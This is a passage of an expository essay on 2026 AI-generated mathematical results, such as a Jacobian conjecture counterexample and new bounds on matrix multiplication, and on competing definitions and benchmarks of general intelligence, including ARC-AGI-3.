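- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the function maps (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone who knows some calculus can check this by hand.

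Finding it was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explains why brute force was unlikely to work. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so a function with three outputs has 360. The determinant can have degree 18, so 1,329 of its coefficients must be zero. (The post prints 1,299, but its formula gives 1,329.) Even if the 360 coefficients could only be whole numbers from −12 to 12, there would be about 10⁵⁰³ functions to try.

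Tao's explanation relies on a simpler function, which multiplies two polynomials:

1. Take *L* = *as* + *bt* and *Q* = *cs*² + *dst* + *et*², and let the function output the coefficients of *LQ*. The product typically has three linear factors, any of which could have been *L*. So three different inputs give the same output.
2. Require *a*²*e* − *abd* + *b*²*c* = 1. This prevents *L* from sharing a root with *Q*, so a small change to the input can't turn one of the three factorisations into another. It also rules out doubling *L* and halving *Q*, which would leave the product the same. Now the function is reversible near every point, but not overall.
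3. Require *ad* + *bc* = 1 as well, which fixes one coefficient of the product and leaves three outputs. The allowed inputs must now correspond exactly to ordinary three-dimensional space. If *a* isn't zero, the two conditions determine *d* and *e* from the other numbers. If *a* is zero, they become *b*²*c* = 1 and *bc* = 1, so *b* and *c* must both be 1, and *d* and *e* can be anything. The two cases fit together so well that polynomials in three unrestricted numbers describe every allowed input.

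The three points above correspond to the three ways to factor *s*²*t* − *t*³/4, which equals *t*(*s* − *t*/2)(*s* + *t*/2). *L* is *t* for the first point, *s* − *t*/2 for the second, and −(*s* + *t*/2) for the third. Tao calls the last step a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed. Quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, he said that there are a lot of polynomials and that checking them all is hard for people but not for machines. Given the numbers above, no machine could check them all, but a search that assumed the right symmetry would have been far smaller. If one divides *x* by some number and multiplies *y* by it and *z* by its square, each of the three outputs is multiplied by a power of that number. Requiring this symmetry from the start would leave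 26 coefficients instead of 360, and 36 equations instead of 1,329.

Mathematicians worked out the geometric explanation after seeing the formula. The formula alone doesn't show whether Fable found it by multiplying polynomials, by a search with the right symmetry, or in some other way.

### Faster multiplication of matrices

The ordinary way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method recursively to blocks of larger matrices reduces the total to about *n*^2.81. By 2024, researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, and many expected the true limit to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a machine-generated proof in October 2026 that an exponent of 9/4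 is possible, and a proof in November that no lower exponent is.

OpenAI's first proof didn't construct an algorithm. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, does, and the main trick is surprisingly simple. Suppose one wants to multiply a polynomial *A* by each of *P*₁ to *P*₁₀, all with three coefficients. It is enough to multiply *A* by the nine differences *P*₁ − *zP*₂, *P*₂ − *zP*₃ and so on. If one shifts each result one place further than the last and adds them up, everything cancels except

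*AP*₁ − *z*⁹*AP*₁₀.

These two products don't overlap, so one can read off *AP*₁ and then work out the others in turn, which gives ten products from nine multiplications. This alone saves nothing, because each difference is one coefficient longer than the original polynomials. But the cancellation also leaves a gap between the two remaining products. Pass generalises a step in OpenAI's proof to fit part of an eleventh product into that gap.

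Repeating the trick in many variables multiplies the gain. Pass's formula gives an exponent of 2.367 when starting with ten differences, which is below the old record, and 2.261 when starting with 100. The limit is 9/4. The method is useless in practice because it would save time only for extremely large matrices.

The proof that nothing can beat 9/4 is 111 pages long and takes a less obvious route. It shows that a faster method could be used to keep shrinking certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. A separate proof shows that these networks can't be shrunk that far. In May, Gowers had been relieved that OpenAI's model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because a proof seemed to need a major new idea. The November result is a proof and is much harder to reduce to a few short hints.

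### An operator that leaves nothing in place

An operator turns each vector in a space into another vector. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. For example, the axis of a rotation is invariant because the rotation leaves every point on it in place. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, two or more, every operator has an invariant subspace besides zero and the whole space. For decades, nobody knew whether every operator on ℓ², a standard infinite-dimensional space, also has such a subspace that is closed, meaning that it contains all its limit points. In December 2026, an internal Claude model at Anthropic constructed an operator on ℓ² and proved that it has no such closed subspace.

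According to Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026), Claude's construction uses nilpotent operators, which turn every vector into zero when applied enough times. For example, the operator that turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into (0, *x*, *y*) turns every vector into zero after three steps. Each finite piece has an invariant subspace, which in this example consists of the vectors (0, 0, *z*). The construction combines such pieces into larger and larger spaces, making small adjustments along the way. The operator without an invariant subspace appears only in the infinite limit, so no search through finite examples could have found it.

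### What the model did and what others did

The unit distance result is the clearest case of a model working alone. OpenAI used a general-purpose model without added software to guide it through proof strategies, and the model produced the mathematics in one go. People chose the problem, as part of a collection of Erdős problems, and checked the answer. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) says one person ran the model and two others verified the proof. Sawin and others later simplified the proof.

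The division of labour is less clear for the Jacobian counterexample. According to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the formula.

Prompts can matter even when they contain no mathematics. In an August post about a result on the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude was sceptical at first and reached the result after "some encouraging prompts". Such prompts are a very short hint by Gowers's measure.

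Proof checkers such as Lean, which test every step of a formal proof, make a long machine-generated proof much easier to trust, though they don't show where its ideas came from. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reran the formal proof through three separate checkers, and it passed all of them. Maier reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that had no formal proofs, after someone found a sign error.

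It is also hard to know how often the models fail. Melanie Matchett Wood, another contributor to the unit distance paper, points out that we can't tell from one success how many times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. When OpenAI announced ten new results in the summer, each costing under $2,000, Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Ten solutions from twenty problems would show far more reliable ability than ten from two thousand, although the solutions would contain the same new structure in both cases.

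Much more computing went into the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can lead to infinite speeds. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, a total of about a century of continuous work.

Who had the main idea is in dispute. The Straits Times reports in *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had released AI-assisted work on related equations a few hours earlier. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after hearing about their research, and of copying the unusual approach they had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. Live Science reported in September that OpenAI also ruled out any influence from the prompts Buckmaster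 had given its coding tool in the preceding two months.

If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the strategy and the agents carried it out, which would still have required a lot of difficult mathematics. If OpenAI is right, the agents also found the strategy independently. The published statements don't settle who is right, so the unit distance proof is better evidence that a model can find an approach for itself.

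### Solving and understanding

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians then spent years simplifying the solution, connecting it to other ideas and teaching it to students. The medallists fear that a rush of true-or-false answers will leave no time for this work.

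In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. They already accept computer-assisted proofs and arguments spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb.

Mathematicians' use of the 2026 results is a stronger reply. Tao explained the Jacobian formula one day after the announcement. Pass turned an abstract existence proof into an explicit method within a month. Bloom gave "a moderated yes" when asked whether the unit distance result had improved our understanding of discrete geometry, because the result showed that number theory matters more in that field than anyone had suspected.

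So machine-generated solutions can quickly lead to understanding. But people did most of the explaining, with some help from AI, and they may not keep up if solutions come much faster. The medallists' point also applies to the models. The unit distance proof sets out the structure that makes it work, but the Jacobian formula can be correct without any person or model knowing why.

### Laws of nature

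The Next Web reports that the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians on AI, argues that technology companies are drawn to mathematics because software can check formal proofs automatically. A model can generate thousands of candidate proofs and get immediate feedback on which are valid. Proposed laws of nature are harder to check because they may fit every existing measurement and still be wrong, and only a new observation can reveal the mistake.

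By the late 1800s, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicted. In 1894, Asaph Hall showed that the discrepancy would disappear if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Einstein's general relativity, completed in 1915, also gives 43 arcseconds. The two laws differ for the earth, whose orbit should turn by an extra 10 arcseconds per century according to Hall's law and 4 according to Einstein's. Rewarding a system only for matching Mercury's orbit would not favor Einstein's law over Hall's, and Hall's changes only one number in Newton's law.

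Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity. Unlike an ordinary language model, such a system couldn't have read the answer.

The test would be hard to run fairly. Any later text left in the training data could reveal the answer, and a model trained only on old texts would have far less data than current models. Einstein had also done some of the work by 1911. He had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and had predicted that the sun bends starlight, though by only half the correct amount.

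The wording of the question also matters, because a prompt that asked for a theory of gravity based on curved spacetime would contain most of the hints a physicist needed. If the system proposed a thousand theories, examiners who know general relativity could pick out the right one, whereas physicists at the time had to wait until the eclipse of 1919 to measure how much the sun bends starlight. A fair test would require the system to choose a theory itself and say which observation would prove it wrong.

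Researchers can prevent a model from recalling the answer from old texts by inventing a law. In a simulated world where gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.5, doubling the distance makes the pull 5.7 times weaker, instead of the four times that Newton's law predicts. A model that only remembered Newton's law would get this wrong. If the model could also choose its own experiments, it would have to decide which measurements distinguish one possible law from another. The orbit-prediction models learned from a fixed set of orbits, so they had no such choice. But whoever invents a law knows the answer and has already decided which quantities matter, which nobody has done for an unexplained part of nature.

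## Whether the result is general intelligence

The third claim is that a network with deep structure is generally intelligent. A chess network can find a great deal of structure and remain narrow, so whether the claim holds depends on how much else a system must do to count as generally intelligent. One can judge general intelligence by how many tasks a system does well, how quickly it learns a new task, or whether it can form new explanations. Someone who had memorised the procedures of every trade would do well by the first measure but might still be unable to work out how to use an unfamiliar machine. Much of the disagreement about current systems comes from people using different measures.

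### A score over every environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns this into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^−*K*(*μ*) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

The sum covers every computable environment *μ*. *V* is the reward that agent *π* can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

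Suppose there are only two environments, one with a 3-bit program and one with a 10-bit program. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0 in the complicated one gets 0.1125 in total. An agent that scores 0.8 in the simple environment and 1 in the complicated one gets 0.1010. The agent that fails in the complicated environment therefore counts as more intelligent.

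Mastering a single rich domain adds almost nothing to a network's score on this scale. If the shortest program for chess is 2,000 bits long, perfect play adds less than 10⁻⁶⁰² to the score. To score highly, a network would have to find structure in a great many environments, above all simple ones.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify the weighting. The weighting also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time, so an environment whose rewards depend on predicting a strong pseudorandom generator gets a high weight even though no feasible agent could do well in it. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tested agents on a random sample of programs instead. The formula makes the idea of breadth precise,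 but nobody can use it to determine whether a particular language model is generally intelligent.

### The experience a skill takes

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that breadth of skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows. Leaving out several weights, each task contributes

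generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

where the difficulty is greater the more the test differs from the practice. Suppose two systems become equally good at a game with a difficulty of 0.5. Both start with relevant knowledge worth 0.2, but one needs experience worth 0.2 and the other needs 0.8. The faster learner gets 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and the slower one gets 0.5/1 = 0.5.

By this definition, a network can find deep structure and still be unintelligent. A network that finds a rule only after 20 billion tokens of practice has learned slowly, however good the rule is. The third claim holds only if the structure a network already has helps it learn the next thing with less practice.

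*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds a risk in both approaches. Definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems easily meet them. Chollet's definition may be too narrow when people apply it through one class of puzzles, because it then measures only aptitude for those puzzles.

### Comparisons with people

In 2023, Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on how a system compares with people across most tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises them. A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counted as a Virtuoso in a narrow field, while the language models of 2024 were only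 "Emerging", the level below Competent. A system at the 99th percentile in 40% of tasks and the 30th in the rest would also be Emerging, because it falls below the median in most tasks.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. A network that relied on hundreds of local rules, like those in the Othello network, would therefore rate the same as one that relied on a single compact law, if both performed equally well. But their tasks include learning new skills, so a fixed collection of rules wouldn't be enough. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scheme treats systems as either narrow or general, and propose five degrees of generality. Degrees suit trained networks better, because no point in training marks when a network becomes general.

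*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human cognition into broad abilities based on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Ten abilities count for 10% each. GPT-4 scored about 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The total can be misleading, because a system that was perfect at everything except storing long-term memories would score 90% and still not remember its work from one day to the next.

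Another difficulty is that the ten abilities come from studies of people. A person who can multiply ten-digit numbers mentally probably has an excellent working memory, but a calculator can multiply them without the abilities that usually go with this skill in people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the DeepMind levels, says that existing tests don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

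Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, now uses a simpler scale. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains that minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, while full AGI also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. Legg gave a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later.

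In 2026, before the date Legg gave for minimal AGI, trained systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This conflicts with the scale, on which machines acquire ordinary abilities before exceptional ones.

### Learning games without instructions

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 was 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner a year later scored 91.25%.

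Some of this ability is skill at one type of puzzle. A network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored nearly 36% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, and it is too small to store much knowledge about anything else.

ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, consists of small games with no instructions. In one game, the player is in a maze with guards and moving patrols and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that systems are scored against the second best of ten first-time players. If that person needs *h* actions for a level and the system needs *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

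People could solve every game, but in March every leading model scored below 1%. The organisers planned to stop a system after it had taken five times as many actions as a human, and a level completed within that limit earns at least 4%, so the models must have failed at nearly every level. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one common failure, in which a model correctly identified what a single action did but misinterpreted the game as a whole.

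That changed within months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported a score of 30.2%, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September:

| Model | With only its own notes | With its reasoning carried over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The columns differ in what the model retains. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, software that fits the developer's own system preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets long. Constantin (2026) attributes the 99.9% score to this software in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

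That seems only partly right. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting with the software, and between 17.5% and 62.7% without it. Astra could evidently work out the rules but lost too much of its work between moves, whereas the people it competed with could remember their earlier thinking. Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1% on one game using a program written by hand for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game using the same program. In that case, the program's author had supplied the knowledge of the game.

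In the better setup, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra meets that standard for the skills in these games. However, ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

The action count also leaves out what Astra learned before the game began. Training a model on thousands of similar games would reduce the number of actions it needed, but would also increase the experience and priors that count against it under Chollet's formula. Including these in the comparison would require knowing what was in the training data.

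### Why the same agents can score 79% and 25%

Performance in a maze that takes a few minutes is weak evidence of how a system would handle a week of work. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its agents could do the work of a research intern, meaning well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. In a second report in November, it estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

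The averages combine very different success rates. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the report, also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train.

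The agents could be equally reliable at each step of both kinds of work and still produce these figures. An agent that gets each step right 95.3% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will complete 79% of five-step tasks and 25% of 29-step tasks. Alternatively, the agents may have found the structure of one kind of work and be relying on shortcuts for the other. Comparing tasks with the same number of steps would help distinguish these explanations. Changes over time are also hard to interpret because researchers may assign harder tasks as the agents improve.

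Human ability is uneven too. A good surgeon may be a poor driver, and we don't conclude that the surgeon lacks general intelligence. But we know roughly which abilities go together in people, so we can guess what a surgeon can do from a short conversation. A model's success at one task is weaker evidence of how it will do at another. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner concludes that systems may satisfy different definitions of AGI at very different times. Serious people announced AGI's arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others put it a decade or more away.

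### The case that it has already arrived

The February announcement was a comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). It begins with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge converses by text and has to say who is human. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The comment's best argument is that it is only fair to judge AI by the standards we apply to one another. No person can do everything, people make mistakes, and a mind needn't resemble ours to be general. The comment concludes that, by those standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

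One objection, made in *Turing cycles* (2026), is that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same thing. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd similarly calls current AI impressively general but not yet AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes further, arguing in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks test particular abilities under controlled conditions, so passing them doesn't entail general intelligence.

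A stronger objection to the comment came a month after it appeared, when leading models scored below 1% on games that untrained people could solve. The models had broad abilities, but by Chollet's standard they were bad at learning. This objection was much weaker by September, because Astra had learned the games. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra impressive but asks how robustly it can model new situations, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks.

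### What might still be missing

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks that language models lack a way to learn from experience. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen if they act. The best argument for this view is that nobody can prepare a system for everything. A new employee learns over several months which customers pay late and which machine jams. A model whose weights stay fixed after training retains nothing from one job to the next unless somebody gives it a record of earlier ones.

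Reinforcement learning addresses part of Sutton's complaint, because a model trained on whether its code works is corrected by the consequences. Astra also learned from its own actions within each game. Records may also do more than one would expect. The winning paper in the 2026 ARC Prize, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, gives a model a complete history of what it saw and did, which it can search by writing code. This works well for facts and explicit rules. A skill built up over a thousand attempts seems less likely to survive as notes, and games that last a few hundred moves are too short to settle this.

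Yann LeCun's objection concerns what models predict. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who led AI research at Meta for many years, wants a network to predict a summary of the next observation instead of every detail. If *e* is the part that summarises an observation *x*, and *p* is the part that predicts the next summary from the current one and an action *a*, training reduces

‖*p*(*e*(*x*ₜ), *a*ₜ) − *e*(*x*ₜ₊₁)‖².

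For a video of a car passing a tree, the summary can keep the car's speed and leave out the movement of every leaf. This helps because a network that has to predict every pixel is graded mostly on noise. But an encoder that gives every picture the same summary reduces the error to zero, so designers have to add something to prevent this.

Astra is evidence against the stronger version of this objection, that a language model can't build a useful world model at all. It wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as compact logical rules and used them to plan. But the games are deterministic, with little noise to ignore, so they don't test the case that worries LeCun most.

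LeCun also rejects the goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, questions whether humans are truly general and calls AGI a flawed concept. On this view, what matters is how well a system can adapt and specialise. The point about humans is fair, but it doesn't make "general" meaningless. Chollet also says intelligence always has a scope, and he proposes the human range as the scope for AI.

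The physicist David Deutsch thinks the missing element is the ability to create explanations. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagines an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment. It could predict that a spaceship of a given design would explode on take-off, but it couldn't explain why or how to design a better one. The oracle predicts perfectly, so if Deutsch is right, lower loss alone can never be enough to make a network generally intelligent.

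The oracle could be useful without explaining anything if one asked it about a million designs and kept the best, but somebody would still have to think of the designs, and a million variations on a bad idea may all fail. A better reply is that a real predictor, unlike an oracle, has limited room, so it can't store every result and may have to represent causes. The orbit networks show that a predictor can also save room without reaching an explanation, since an ellipse describes an orbit compactly without giving its cause.

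Deutsch's standard could be met. At an event in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether a model that worked out quantum gravity, and could tell the story of how and why it did so, would convince him. Deutsch said it would. The unit distance proof is somewhat similar, because the record of the model's reasoning shows how it reached an approach that experts had passed over. The evidence from ordinary research is weaker. According to OpenAI staff, people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though one researcher who worked on pre-training said that an agent had suggested important ideas. ARC Prize plans to focus its next test, due in early 2027, on tasks that require new ideas.

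### The case for more of the same

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most of what looks like separate techniques just draws on the intelligence that comes from training a better predictor. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) supports this with the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's code that the models hadn't trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

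During the same months, OpenAI's models went from under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 to nearly 100%, and its agents' success rate on research tasks doubled. Nobody had designed the loss to measure skill at mazes or experiments. If the loss improves along with so many abilities, it is natural to suspect that the abilities have a common source and that more scale and reinforcement learning will produce the remaining ones.

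The earlier part of the graph supports this argument less. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in between came from later training and from reasoning models. Pachocki accepts the general point, and Mint's *Explained* quotes him as saying that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. Scale and reinforcement learning together may still suffice, but the loss can't be a complete measure of either. OpenAI also measured the loss on a small amount of its own code, which provides little evidence about medicine or law.

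### One ability or many

Abilities that all improve together might still be separate. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can correlate without any general ability behind them. If there are 100 unrelated small skills and each test draws on a random 50 of them, two tests will share about 25 skills, and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. A statistician would find a strong common factor in the scores, although the people who took the tests have no general ability. Similarly, a network that trains on more of everything can improve at everything without having a general ability.

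Results on ARC-AGI suggest that some abilities are separate. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, with 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3% and 97.5%. The two models may not have had the same kind of memory in the games, which could account for part of the gap between their game scores. But if the puzzles measured a general ability to learn new rules, a model that solved four fifths of them should score higher than 2.55% on the games. The transfer experiments also suggest that some abilities are separate, since training in one subject helped some others and harmed the rest.

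Still, structure in many domains could produce one ability. Suppose a rule takes a million weights to store. A network with a trillion weights has room for a million rules, so it can learn a separate rule for each kind of problem if its training data contain a thousand kinds, but not if they contain a billion. In the second case it runs out of room for rules, just as it runs out of room for a table of answers in multiplication, and it can do well only by learning how to work out a rule from the examples in front of it. The experiments that gave each sequence a new cellular automaton rule were designed to put networks in this position.

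If a network learns a procedure for finding rules, that procedure is the general ability, and the rules are mostly a means of acquiring it. But training also has to find the procedure, so the procedure can go wrong in the same ways as any other learned rule. The network may instead learn to choose among familiar strategies, which works until a problem requires one it doesn't have. Even a good procedure will be biased towards the kinds of structure that were common in training, because no learning method is best for every possible world.

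Astra's performance in the games is the best evidence so far that such a procedure can emerge, because it had to find each game's rules and goal by acting. To show that the procedure is general, researchers would have to test it on tasks with different kinds of rules. They could give the same model, with the same memory, a laboratory instrument it has never seen, a card game whose players bluff, and a language with no written grammar, and measure how much experience it needs with each. If the model has a single ability to find rules, it should learn all three quickly.
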